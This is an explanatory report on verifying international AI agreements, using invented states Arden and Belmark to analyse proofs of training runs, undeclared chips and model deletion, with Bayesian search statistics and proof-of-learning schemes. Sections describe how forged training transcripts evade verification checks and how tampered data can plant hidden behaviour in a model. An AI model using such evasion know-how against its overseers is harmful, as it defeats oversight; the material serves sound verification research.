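# Verifying AI training and deletion: why presence is easier to prove than absence

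## What parties to an AI agreement would have to prove

Verification is how each party to an agreement checks whether the others are keeping it. Nuclear arms control relies on inspectors, satellite images and lists of sites. An agreement to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI) would need ways to check different claims, such as that a developer trained a certain model, that a data center did no forbidden work during a given period, or that a company erased a model it promised to give up. States may not sign without such checks. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether its parties can tell who is complying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying worry that a state that shows restraint alone may fall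 behind its rivals and still face the hazards it hoped to avoid, because the rivals' systems can cause them too.

The prover is the party whose compliance is in question, and the verifier is the party that checks it. Baker and colleagues took both terms from computer security. A prover may be a company, or a government that answers for the companies on its territory. A verifier may be another state, as when the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's weapons, or a body acting for many states, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The verifier's work ends with a finding. The IAEA, for example, mostly refers apparent breaches to the UN Security Council and leaves penalties to states. A prover can refuse to show anything, but in nuclear practice a party that refuses is presumed to have something to hide, and an AI agreement could make refusal itself a violation.

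### Training, weights and chips

The AI models at issue consist largely of a long list of numbers, called weights. To train a model, the developer's chips run a batch of examples through it, measure the error in its output, adjust the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeat with the next batch for weeks or months. This whole computation is called a training run. A later run can start from finished weights and change them further, which is also training. During a run, the developer saves copies of the current weights, called checkpoints, so that a hardware fault does not erase weeks of work.

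Inference is the use of a finished model. The chips combine a question with the model's weights to produce an answer, and the weights do not change. Chips that do inference can generally also do training, so a verifier cannot tell which is happening just from seeing that a data centre is busy. Weights are also easy to copy, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training.

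The usual measure of a run's size is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. If one high-end AI chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 5,000 of them do 2 × 10¹⁸ a second and reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 58 days. This is roughly the smallest scale that concerns Baker and colleagues, who call AI development "large-scale" if it uses thousands of high-end chips over multiple months. They add that a practical agreement might start at hundreds of thousands of chips, since the most advanced developers were already near that level in early 2025.

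A cluster is a set of AI chips under one owner's control. A data centre is the building, and it may house several clusters. Baker and colleagues count chips in many places as one cluster if a single owner controls them. They admit that this usage is unconventional and adopt it for brevity.

### Five claims in one agreement

Two invented states, Arden and Belmark, sign a two-year agreement. Neither may train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, except that a run already under way at signing may finish if its owner declares it. Each state hands over a list of its AI clusters and the work they do. Belmark also agrees to delete an older model, Heron, which both governments consider too good at breaking into computer systems. In practice each state would check the other, but for simplicity this section treats Belmark as the prover and Arden as the verifier. Belmark would have to prove five claims.

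- **(A) A run has started or taken place.** Belmark invokes the exception, and so has to show that its run existed on the day of signature. Had Belmark kept a run secret and Arden got wind of it, Arden would have the same claim to prove, as accuser.
- **(B) A declared run matches its description.** Belmark puts the run at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on a listed collection of text and code. Arden wants to know whether the run had this size and used this data, and whether the model that Belmark presents at the end really came out of it.
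- **(C) Known chips did nothing undeclared.** One cluster on Belmark's list has 5,000 chips and, according to the declaration, does inference for hospitals and banks. If Belmark switched it to training, it would reach the ceiling in the 58 days worked out above.
- **(D) No undeclared chips are in use.** A warehouse that is missing from Belmark's list could do the same. Even 500 chips, at the same rate, would get to 10²⁵ FLOP in about 19 months, which is inside the term of the agreement.
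- **(E) The prover has deleted a model.** Belmark wipes the machines that ran Heron. Arden needs to know that those machines no longer hold the weights, and also that no copy sits on a drive somewhere else.

### Correctness and completeness

Most of this depends on what Belmark declares. In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, organisations report which large clusters they own and what they use them for. The report on use includes model weights, training and usage data, and training code. Because these are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, Baker and colleagues want provers to submit them through technology that lets a verifier test the material without taking a copy.

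A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything the agreement covers. Belmark's list of clusters could be accurate in every line and still be incomplete if it left out a cluster in the warehouse.

Claims A and B are about correctness. They concern a run that happened, with a date, a size and a result, and Belmark can produce evidence of it. Claims C, D and E are about completeness. They are true only if there was no other work on the known chips, there are no other chips, and there are no other copies, respectively. Completeness is harder to prove because the evidence has to cover every place where such work, chips or copies might be. The part of claim B that reads "Belmark trained the model on the listed data" describes something that happened, but if the agreement needs the words "and on no other data", claim B also requires proof of completeness.

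Baker and colleagues divide the problem along nearly the same line, in a framework adapted from the IAEA's. The verifier has two goals, to confirm that declared uses of large-scale compute (chips and the work they do) comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. Achieving both would show that every large-scale use complies, since each use is either declared or undeclared. For declared uses, the verifier has to establish that the declaration is accurate (subgoal 1.A) and that the declared use is allowed (1.B). The second check is needed because a prover might accurately declare a violation and hope that nobody notices, for example by listing training data that contains prohibited biological sequences. For undeclared uses, the verifier has to rule out hidden work on known clusters (2.A) and hidden clusters (2.B), whether these stand alone or are inside a known data centre.

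| Claim | Concerns | Matter of | Nearest subgoal in Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a run has started or taken place | something that exists | correctness | 1.A |
| B: a declared run matches its description | something that exists | correctness | 1.A, with 1.B for whether the run was allowed |
| C: known chips did nothing undeclared | an absence | completeness | 2.A |
| D: no undeclared chips are in use | an absence | completeness | 2.B |
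| E: the prover has deleted a model | an absence | completeness | none |

Deletion has no row in their scheme because the scheme accounts for the use of chips. Baker and colleagues chose chips partly because they are bulky, whereas stored data takes up far less space and is harder to track. A copy of Heron on a drive uses no compute. If Belmark ran that copy for millions of people, the checks for hidden work and hidden clusters ought to catch such a large undeclared use, but they might well miss a small team running it now and then. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this gap and that a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) may be dangerous even in small-scale use.

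The subgoals can also be used to find the weak point of a verification system. A prover who means to cheat will pick the route with the lowest chance of detection. If the verifier would catch a false declaration nine times in ten but a hidden cluster only three times in ten, the system's chance of catching a cheater is about three in ten, however good its other checks are. Baker and colleagues note that a prover could also split a forbidden run between routes. Belmark could do half on the hospital cluster and half in the warehouse, and stay under 10²⁵ FLOP in both places. To allow for this, they suggest a margin, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit.

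### The pacing calls and the White House accord

Arden and Belmark are invented, but during 2026 people who run the largest AI companies began to ask for limits that would require proof of the same claims. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* says the world does not have these tools today, and it does not commit any company to anything.

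Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and the essay, published on 12 September, contains a plan in three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
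3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

The embedded evaluators are the only commitment in Amodei's essay, and only Anthropic makes it. Amodei also says that "pacing" does not mean halting training. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the call and promised to adopt such evaluators too, while Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right" and named no policy, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from release, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A promise to hold back releases would restrict deployment but not training.

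In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that the evaluators had begun work at Anthropic by November. Amodei also proposes a law that legislators could pass, with speed limits meant to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the development of their successors, but calls a pause in AI development both infeasible and undesirable.

President Trump signed the White House accord on 29 September with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of "controls and audits". Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. An internal team makes sure that this monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether it works, and a committee of the board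 receives the reports. The signatories accept that it may "make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. For now the accord is voluntary, and Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that it provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the deadlines that the White House announced on 3 December. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

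The outside checkers now being introduced have a narrow remit. Embedded evaluators come closest to verifying claim B. Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, expects them to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the training practices it claims to follow. With access like an employee's, they might also notice undeclared work on the company's own clusters, though Amodei does not include that task in his outline of the step. The accord's auditors will assess whether a company's controls operate as intended. None of the four layers caps training or requires a company to list its chips or delete a model, so a company can satisfy all four without proving C, D or E.

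Limits on training would change this. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks Amodei's second step may extend to the amount of compute used in training, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. A company that accepted a cap on compute would have to show that it had not exceeded the cap elsewhere (claims C and D). The firm also warns that US antitrust law may treat an agreement among competitors to slow down as an illegal restriction of output, even if its purpose is safety. This is one reason Amodei thinks some forms of coordination need government support. Holland & Knight expects the third step, between states, to require verified compliance and international inspection. Harack and colleagues think rules on AI development in data centres could become verifiable within a few years if governments make a serious effort. One scheme they describe would need special-purpose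 verification hardware in the data centres and a separate facility, verified by both sides, for running checks on confidential data.

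## Why finding something proves more than finding nothing

Belmark's claims A and B are existence claims, which one good instance proves. If Belmark produces a genuine record of its declared run, Arden need not look anywhere else. Claims C, D and E are claims of absence, which one instance refutes. A single training job on the hospital cluster would disprove claim C, but no single observation could prove it, because chips that serve hospitals at noon on Tuesday may have trained a model on Monday night.

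Verifiers cannot strictly prove or refute a claim, because their evidence can mislead them. Someone may forge a record, or a sensor may go off for no reason. The difference between showing presence and showing absence is therefore one of degree, and it depends on how often a search misses a real breach and how often it raises a false alarm.

### What one search is worth

Suppose Arden puts the chance that Belmark is hiding a training run at 10%, and then searches. If there is a covert run, the search finds it 70% of the time. If there is none, the search still signals one 0.01% of the time, which is a false alarm. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance of a covert run after a find:

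P(run | find) = P(run) × P(find | run) ÷ [P(run) × P(find | run) + P(no run) × P(find | no run)]

P(find | run) is the chance of a find if there is a run. With Arden's figures, the result is 0.07 ÷ (0.07 + 0.00009), or about 99.9%.

Of 100,000 states in Belmark's position, 10,000 would be hiding a run. Searches would find 7,000 of these runs, miss 3,000, and raise 9 false alarms among the 90,000 innocent states. So 7,000 of the 7,009 finds would be real, and 3,000 of the 92,991 clean searches, or 3.2%, would have missed a run. A find therefore raises Arden's estimate of the chance that Belmark is hiding a run from 10% to near certainty, while a clean search lowers it only to about 3%.

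The two error rates explain the difference. A find is 7,000 times as likely when there is a run as when there is none (70% against 0.01%). A clean search is only about 3.3 times as likely when there is no run as when there is one (99.99% against 30%). For a clean search to be evidence as strong as a find, the method would have to miss only one run in 7,000.

False alarms are not necessarily rarer than misses. With a crude sensor that gave a false alarm 5% of the time, a find would raise Arden's 10% to only 61%. A find is usually stronger evidence than this because the verifier can follow it up. If a tip or a power reading points to a building, inspectors can search it for chips, logs and weights, whereas a clean search gives them no building to inspect. In *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues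 (2026) model polio surveillance in Nigeria and set the rate of false positives to zero because health workers follow up every positive result until they have confirmed it. An AI verifier probably could not assume a rate of zero, and even rare false alarms add up if searches are frequent.

The result also depends on how suspicious Arden was to begin with.

| Chance of a covert run before the search | After a find | After a clean search |
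|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.6% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 99.99% | 23% |

After inspectors find something, a trusting government's estimate of the chance of cheating ends up within two percentage points of a suspicious one's, but after a clean search the two are still more than 20 points apart. This matters between rivals because a hostile faction in Arden could accept everything in the inspectors' report of a clean search and still believe, without contradiction, that Belmark may well be cheating.

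Somebody therefore has to decide how much doubt is tolerable. Baker and colleagues mention 90% confidence as a level that a verifier might accept. A government that starts with 10% suspicion has that confidence before it searches, while one that starts at 50% still lacks it after a clean search. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article for War on the Rocks, gives a precedent for how governments make such choices. By early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Inspections offered reassurance because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they also gave opportunities for spying. In Daley's account, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The treaty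 that the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

### Repeated searches and shared blind spots

An obvious remedy is to search again. If each search misses 30% of runs and the misses are independent, meaning that a search is no more likely to miss a run because earlier searches missed it, then two searches will both miss a covert run only 9% of the time. Two clean searches lower Arden's 10% to about 1%, three to 0.3% and four to 0.09%.

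Searches that use the same method, or visit the same places, do not meet this condition. Suppose one covert run in five would be somewhere none of Arden's searches cover, and each search has an 87.5% chance of finding any other run. A single search still catches 70% of runs overall, so the first clean result lowers the chance that there was a covert run to 3.2%, as before. The second lowers it to 2.3% and the third to 2.2%, where it stays however many more searches Arden makes. By then the searches have almost ruled out a run in the places they cover, so searching those places again adds very little.

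Even a weak correlation between checks can undo much of the benefit of running several. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026), a paper on software development with AI agents, gives a formula for the chance that several automated checkers all miss the same fault: pᴷ + ρ(p − pᴷ). Here p is the chance that one checker misses, K is the number of checkers and ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 to 1. Three checkers that each miss 20% of faults will jointly miss 0.8% if they are independent and 20% if they are fully correlated, in which case the second and third add nothing. At a correlation of 0.1 they will jointly miss 2.7%, more than three times the independent figure. The paper leaves open how strongly real checkers are correlated.

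The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, shows how a shared failure can weaken the evidence from finding nothing. Two ships listened for 31 days for the beacons on the aircraft's two flight recorders and heard nothing. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) later estimated how likely the ships were to hear at least one beacon if they passed within range. They gave each beacon an 80% chance of surviving the crash, and the ships a 90% chance of hearing a working beacon within range. If the beacons survived or broke independently, the ships had a 92% chance of hearing at least one. If the beacons survived or broke together, the chance was 72%. Stone and colleagues favoured the second case and settled on 77%.

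Searchers found the wreck in April 2011, in an area that the ships had already covered. The one beacon that investigators recovered gave no signal when connected to a fully charged battery, and Stone and colleagues conclude that both beacons had probably failed. They also say that they should have treated beacon failure and the position of the wreck as joint unknowns. *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) adds that this would have let them calculate the probability of beacon failure after the silent search. Assuming that the beacons would fail together, the chance that both were dead was 20% before the search. If the wreck lay within range and the ships heard nothing, that chance rose to 0.20 ÷ 0.28, or about 71%. Likewise, if Arden has other grounds for suspecting a run, each clean search should also raise its estimate of the chance that its search method does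 not work.

Polio in Nigeria is a closer parallel, since there the question was whether anything was left to find. For 23 months from August 2014, tests of paralysed children and wastewater detected no wild virus. Nightingale and colleagues estimate that if one child in 100,000 was infected in at least one district, the two systems together had only a 5–9% chance of detecting it in any month. Starting from even odds that the country was free of the virus, they calculate that 23 months without a detection raised the probability to 85%. But the virus was still in Nigeria, and it reappeared in July 2016 in Borno, a state where an insurgency had closed off large areas. In *Continued Endemic Wild Poliovirus Transmission in Security-Compromised Areas*, Nnadi, Damisa and colleagues (2017) report genetic differences between the cases that pointed to prolonged undetected spread.

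One bad outcome does not refute an 85% estimate, and Nightingale and colleagues see the episode as support for their model because its estimate was not confident. An older model did worse. Using data up to March 2015, it gave an 84% chance that the virus was gone and a more than 99% chance that any surviving virus would be detected by the end of that year. Together, these figures imply that if no virus was detected by the end of 2015, the chance that it was still there was about 0.2% or less.

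The blind spot in Nigeria was the areas that the polio programme could not reach. According to *Historical reconstruction of inaccessibility status in Local Government Areas*, many people in the programme had wrongly believed that the populations there were too small and scattered to keep the virus going. The usual measure of surveillance quality did not reveal the problem, since reports of paralysis stayed well above the target rate in most districts throughout. Conflict can hamper both doctors and wastewater samplers, so the two surveillance systems were not fully independent.

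For AI, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification that they call "largely independent": security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A faulty power meter, for example, should not affect whether an engineer talks. But some layers share weaknesses. Whistleblowing and interviews both work less well against a small and loyal team. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) hope that each of their ten methods will cover the others' gaps. Yet satellite images, energy monitoring and customs records all work best against large sites and large shipments, and Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that computing power spread over many smaller sites would be harder to detect. Any estimate of how independent such methods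 are is still a guess, because many of them have yet to be built or tested against a determined opponent.

### How many chips to check

Arden does not have to inspect every chip on Belmark's list. If a share f of the chips has done forbidden work, a chip picked at random is innocent with probability 1 − f. The chance that n such picks are all innocent is (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one find is

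1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of chips are misused, about 300 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one misused chip. If 0.1% are misused, it takes about 3,000. The number of checks needed for a 95% chance is about 3 divided by the fraction of chips misused. These figures assume that checking a misused chip always reveals the misuse. If a check detects it only half the time, the number doubles.

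If the forbidden share of the chips stays the same, the size of the stock hardly matters, so 300 checks work as well for five million chips as for 50,000. But a forbidden run of fixed size takes up a smaller share of a bigger stock. Belmark would need about 400 chips to reach 10²⁵ FLOP over the two years of the agreement. That is 8% of the 5,000-chip hospital cluster, and 36 checks would very probably find one of them. In a national stock of a million chips it is 0.04%, and Arden would need about 7,500 checks for the same chance of finding one.

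Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, estimated the inspections needed worldwide, using a fuller formula that accounts for how often each chip records evidence of its work. Inspectors would have to sample roughly 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP among ten million chips within 30 days of its end. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Ten million chips was more than five times the world's stock in 2022, and the number of inspections grows in proportion to the stock. Shavit promises detection only for runs that reach at least twice the limit, because evidence from before a run crosses the limit doesn't show a violation.

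Experiments in *SciCheck* (2026), a method for checking whether a researcher carried out a declared training run, suggest that the formula holds up in practice. In each run, a forger skipped part of the work, and the verifier repeated ten randomly chosen segments. When the forger skipped a tenth of the segments, the formula predicted that at most 35% of forgeries would pass, and the measured rate was 31–49%. When the forger skipped three tenths, the prediction was at most 3%, and the measured rate was 2–4%. Of the 22 forgeries that passed, 21 did so because the ten chosen segments included none that the forger had skipped.

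Random checks are much weaker when there is very little to find. According to *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026), if the owner of a list has fixed its contents in advance, a random audit of 10% of the items has a better than 99% chance of picking at least one of fifty bad items, but only a 10% chance of picking the bad item if there is just one. A large training run is like the fifty bad items because it needs many chips, while a stolen or hidden model is like the single one. If Belmark kept one copy of Heron on one of 100,000 drives, Arden would have to examine 95,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding it.

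The formula also covers only chips that Arden can pick. If the warehouse is missing from Belmark's list, Arden could check every chip on the list and learn nothing about the chips in the warehouse. Shavit's plan therefore depends on tracking chips from the few factories that make them, so that the verifier knows which chips the prover owns before drawing a sample.

### Whether anyone can prove a negative

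These difficulties seem to support the popular saying that you can't prove a negative. Standage (2011), in *You can show something is definitely dangerous, but not definitely safe*, defends it with the example of black swans: a person may search for one in many ways and fail, yet one may still exist. *You Can Prove a Negative* (2005) rejects the saying and argues that people can prove a negative as well as they can prove anything else. The University of Texas at Austin's logic text *Is It Really Impossible to Prove a Negative?* more usefully distinguishes between kinds of negatives. To prove that there is no life beyond Earth, someone would have to examine the whole universe with foolproof methods or reason from a very exact model of it. Other negatives are easy to prove, often because they can be restated as positive claims.

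In 2009, the philosopher Elliott Sober applied the same Bayesian reasoning as in Arden's search to a related slogan, that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Finding nothing is strong evidence that a thing is absent if the search would very probably have found it if it were there, and weak evidence if the search would probably have missed it. Because even weak evidence counts for a little, the slogan is false but often nearly true. The geologist Dugald Bell, whom historians credit with an early version of the slogan, did not treat it as a general rule. In 1897 Bell dismissed the theory that the sea had once covered much of Britain, because the sea would have left traces in countless places and hardly any had been found.

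To show an absence, a verifier therefore has to make it very likely that a breach would be discovered. This is feasible under three conditions, and the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" fails wherever one of them holds firmly enough.

*Negative Evidence* (Kosko, 2017) gives the example of a university registrar, who can prove that someone never got a degree there by checking the transcripts. This works because the university has one set of records and the registrar can search all of it, but those records don't cover degrees from elsewhere. The Air France investigators also had a closed area to search. They knew the aircraft had come down within 40 nautical miles of its last known position, so each time they searched part of that circle and found nothing, the wreck became more likely to be in the remaining parts.

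Arden can account for the work in a single data centre in this way. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), verified reports on all or nearly all the significant work in one data centre would support the claim that no significant forbidden work took place there. Arden can also narrow its search. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends first setting aside equipment that could not support a large training run, such as personal computers. Neither step rules out the warehouse. With weights, Arden can check the whole memory of one machine but not every place that could hold a small drive.

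A prover can show that something did not happen by accounting for all of a limited resource. An alibi works this way, because nobody can be in two places at once. Witnesses who account for a suspect's whole evening also show that the suspect was not at the scene, and a ten-minute gap doesn't matter if the scene was an hour away. Chips are limited too, since each can do only so many operations a second. "These chips did no forbidden training" then becomes a positive claim, that permitted work used up their capacity or at least left too little for a forbidden run. Compute accounting relies on this idea. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) presents it as a way for a developer to show that it has not trained a model above a FLOP threshold.

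This method cannot rule out a second copy of Heron, because storing one takes almost no compute. Storage is scarce only within a particular device. If Arden's own data fill a machine's whole memory, it has no room for Heron.

If the forbidden act leaves a mark that the prover cannot remove, the verifier can find it later. The mark must also be distinctive. In 1963, distant ground shaking was not enough to verify an underground nuclear explosion, because earthquakes cause it too. Training leaves no such mark by itself, so Shavit proposes creating one. Software built into each chip would save a fingerprint of the weights in the chip's memory at random moments, and inspectors would later compare these fingerprints with the prover's records. Disabling the software would usually mean damaging the chip in ways that an inspector could see.

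Published models might serve as a weaker trace of training. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests matching every publicly available model to a verified training run. If they all match, a large unverified run becomes less likely, although a state that trained a model for secret use would have no reason to publish it. Shavit notes that anyone who has a trained model's weights can copy them undetectably, so copying does not leave even this weak trace.

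With chips, the second and third conditions depend on the first. Arden can account only for the capacity of chips it knows about, and only chips with the logging software would keep a trace. Shavit pointed out in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in circulation, many without the necessary security features and some perhaps impossible for governments to locate. Claim C covers only known chips, so it could in principle meet all three conditions. Claim D could not meet the first until Arden could count chips without relying on Belmark's list. For claim E, Arden can meet the first two for each machine it can examine, but it can meet none of the three for a copy of Heron that had already left the building.

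## Proving that a training run has started or taken place

Claim A is the easiest to prove, since one genuine record can settle it. If Belmark wants to finish a run that was under way at signing, it has a strong incentive to keep such a record and hand it over. But if Arden accuses it of a secret run, Belmark would benefit from destroying the record, and Arden has to piece together evidence from outside. Most published methods assume that the prover hands over records, though these may be false.

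### The training transcript

Shavit calls the necessary record a training transcript. It contains the training data, the training settings and the checkpoints. For the transcript to serve as evidence, Belmark has to fix its contents before learning which parts Arden will examine. It can do this with hashes. A hash is a short string that anyone can compute from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. Belmark can therefore publish a hash to commit itself to a file without revealing it.

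The check then goes as follows:

1. Before training, Belmark commits to its code, its dataset, the order in which the model will see the data, and the starting weights, which are normally random numbers.
2. During the run, Belmark saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and publishes a hash of each.
3. Once the hashes are public, Arden picks some of the intervals at random.
4. Belmark hands over the checkpoint at the start of each chosen interval and the data that the model saw next. Arden confirms that they match the hashes.
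5. Arden repeats the training for that interval and compares the result with Belmark's next checkpoint.

Computer scientists call the last step re-execution. Re-executing the whole run would be the most thorough check, but *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that did this for every run would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Sampling takes far less computing power. Suppose Belmark divides its run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP into 1,000 intervals and forges a tenth of them. Arden would need to repeat 29 random intervals for a 95% chance of finding a forged one. This would take 5,000 chips about five days, compared with nearly six months for the whole run.

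For claim A, Arden can tolerate some forgery. If a tenth of the intervals are fake, the other nine-tenths still happened, so the run took place. Small gaps matter more for claim B, because a short stretch of undeclared data might teach a model something forbidden.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes re-running parts of the training in a data centre that both sides trust, so that a rival cannot obtain Belmark's weights and data. The operator would submit the whole transcript there, and the partial re-run could then verify practically every property of the training run, including the model's design and its data.

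### Forged transcripts

The idea of using checkpoints as evidence comes from a different kind of dispute. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) wanted to help a company show that it had trained a model that someone else had stolen, and to help a developer check work outsourced to strangers' computers. They argued that a thief could not easily invent a training history for a stolen model, because working backwards from the finished weights to plausible earlier ones would take at least as much computation as training forwards.

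Re-execution does not give exactly the same weights, however, because AI chips may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding errors. Jia and colleagues therefore accept a repeated interval if its result lies within a set distance of the recorded checkpoint. This distance has to be larger than the usual rounding differences and much smaller than the gap between two separate runs of the same training. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that a pass shows that the next checkpoint is plausible, but not that the training step produced exactly that checkpoint.

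*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites later work in which dishonest provers could exploit this to produce false proofs with little computation. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which several of the scheme's inventors co-wrote, found that an earlier published attack worked only if the verifier had chosen weak settings. The paper's own forgeries passed under various settings and took a fraction of the computation that the earlier attack needed.

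The tolerance for rounding errors is one source of weakness. Nobody has a precise model of how these errors affect training, so a verifier cannot choose a tolerance that provably accepts every honest step and as few dishonest ones as possible. Another weakness is choosing which intervals to check in a predictable way. Jia and colleagues had saved effort by checking only the largest changes in the weights, because they expected forgeries to contain big jumps. Choosing intervals at random would prevent a forger from planning around the selection. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can design a provably robust check without a better theory of how training works. They also could not prove that having the finished weights doesn't help a forger invent a training history for them, although they had no practical attack that relied on this gap.

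The timing of Belmark's claim helps Arden. These forgeries start from a finished model and construct a false training history for it. Belmark's run is unfinished on the day of signing, so if Belmark has to publish its hashes that day, it does not yet have the final weights to work back from. Fang and colleagues consider such commitments a promising defence. However, Belmark could still present an older model, or somebody else's, as the half-finished product of a new run.

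To prevent that, the verifier needs control over where the run begins. Jia and colleagues proposed a statistical test of whether the starting weights look random, but Choi and colleagues note that such tests are loose enough for a forger to exploit. Their own scheme, which they call proof-of-training-data, takes the choice away from the prover. It computes a seed, s, from the dataset:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

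Here H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the items in the dataset, ∘ joins strings end to end, and r is a 32-bit number that the prover picks so that it can train on the same data more than once. A public program uses the seed s to generate the starting weights and shuffle the data. If Belmark changes a single item, it gets different starting weights and a different order. It can look for a convenient starting point only by trying one seed after another. It also cannot tailor an item to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it does not know what the weights will be when training reaches that item.

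Choi and colleagues also found a way to test every interval with little compute. A language model does better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen, and the advantage then fades. If a checkpoint came from the declared data, its error on those data should be unusually low. The verifier can test this on 1% of the data, using about 1.3% of the compute of the original training, and re-execute only the intervals that look suspicious.

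Researchers tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, which they trained for 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000. The method exposed a transcript they had stitched together from two different runs and another that contained invented checkpoints. The memory effect also appeared in published models with up to a billion weights, and was clearer in the larger ones. The test was much worse at detecting secretly added data. It missed even 50% extra data between two checkpoints, because a verifier cannot test for text it does not know about. Such a large addition did move the weights suspiciously far, but a modest one in a few intervals would escape notice.

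These omissions mainly affect claim B. A more serious limit for claim A is that the scheme does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts at a task. The prover cannot commit to this data in advance because it does not exist until the model produces it. Belmark could use the scheme to prove the first, text-based stage of its run but would need another method for any later reinforcement learning stage.

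In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record every update of the weights instead of one in a thousand. Their software computes a fingerprint of the weights after each update, adds it to a signed chain, and replays a random 1% of the updates during training. In their tests, it caught nearly all data tampering large enough to plant hidden behaviour in a model, including the secret additions that Choi and colleagues' method tends to miss. It slowed the training of a model with two billion weights by at most 19%.

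Rival states should be cautious about these results. The multi-chip speed tests used two chips, while a frontier run uses many thousands. The signing program also runs on the trainer's own computers, and Liu and Sharma assume that obfuscating its code prevents the trainer from copying, altering or imitating it. That may be good enough for the public leaderboard of research models they built it for, but a state's intelligence agency would have far more skill and time to break the program.

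Hardware could sign the record instead. In *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, Aguirre and Millet (2024) used a security chip that most servers already contain. The chip records which software the machine has loaded and ties the training code and data to the resulting weights. Their demonstration covered only fine-tuning, a short further round of training on a finished model, and no third party had audited it.

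### Dating a run

Belmark has to prove both that its run took place and when. Publishing a file's hash on a certain day shows that the file existed by then. Jia and colleagues suggested time-stamping the transcript or publishing it in a public ledger so that a thief could not claim to have published it first.

The important file for Belmark is a checkpoint from well inside the run, because hashes of the code, data and starting weights would show only that it had a plan. Suppose that on the day of signing, Belmark publishes the hashes of the first hundred of its 1,000 checkpoints. If Arden later re-executes a random sample of the first hundred intervals and they all match, Arden has good evidence that Belmark had completed most of the first tenth of the run (3 × 10²⁴ FLOP) by that day.

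A start time in Belmark's own log is much weaker evidence. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes signed records that include a run's start and end times, a checksum of its logs and the hashes of its output. The signature shows who issued the record and that nobody has changed it since, but Belmark could sign a false time.

To show that a run began after a certain date, the prover needs a number that nobody could have predicted before then, such as the result of a public lottery draw. If Belmark computes its starting weights from Tuesday's draw, training from those weights cannot have begun before Tuesday. In Choi and colleagues' formula, the public number could replace r, which the prover would otherwise pick. Arden would have to re-execute the first few intervals, because otherwise Belmark could attach a new beginning to an old run.

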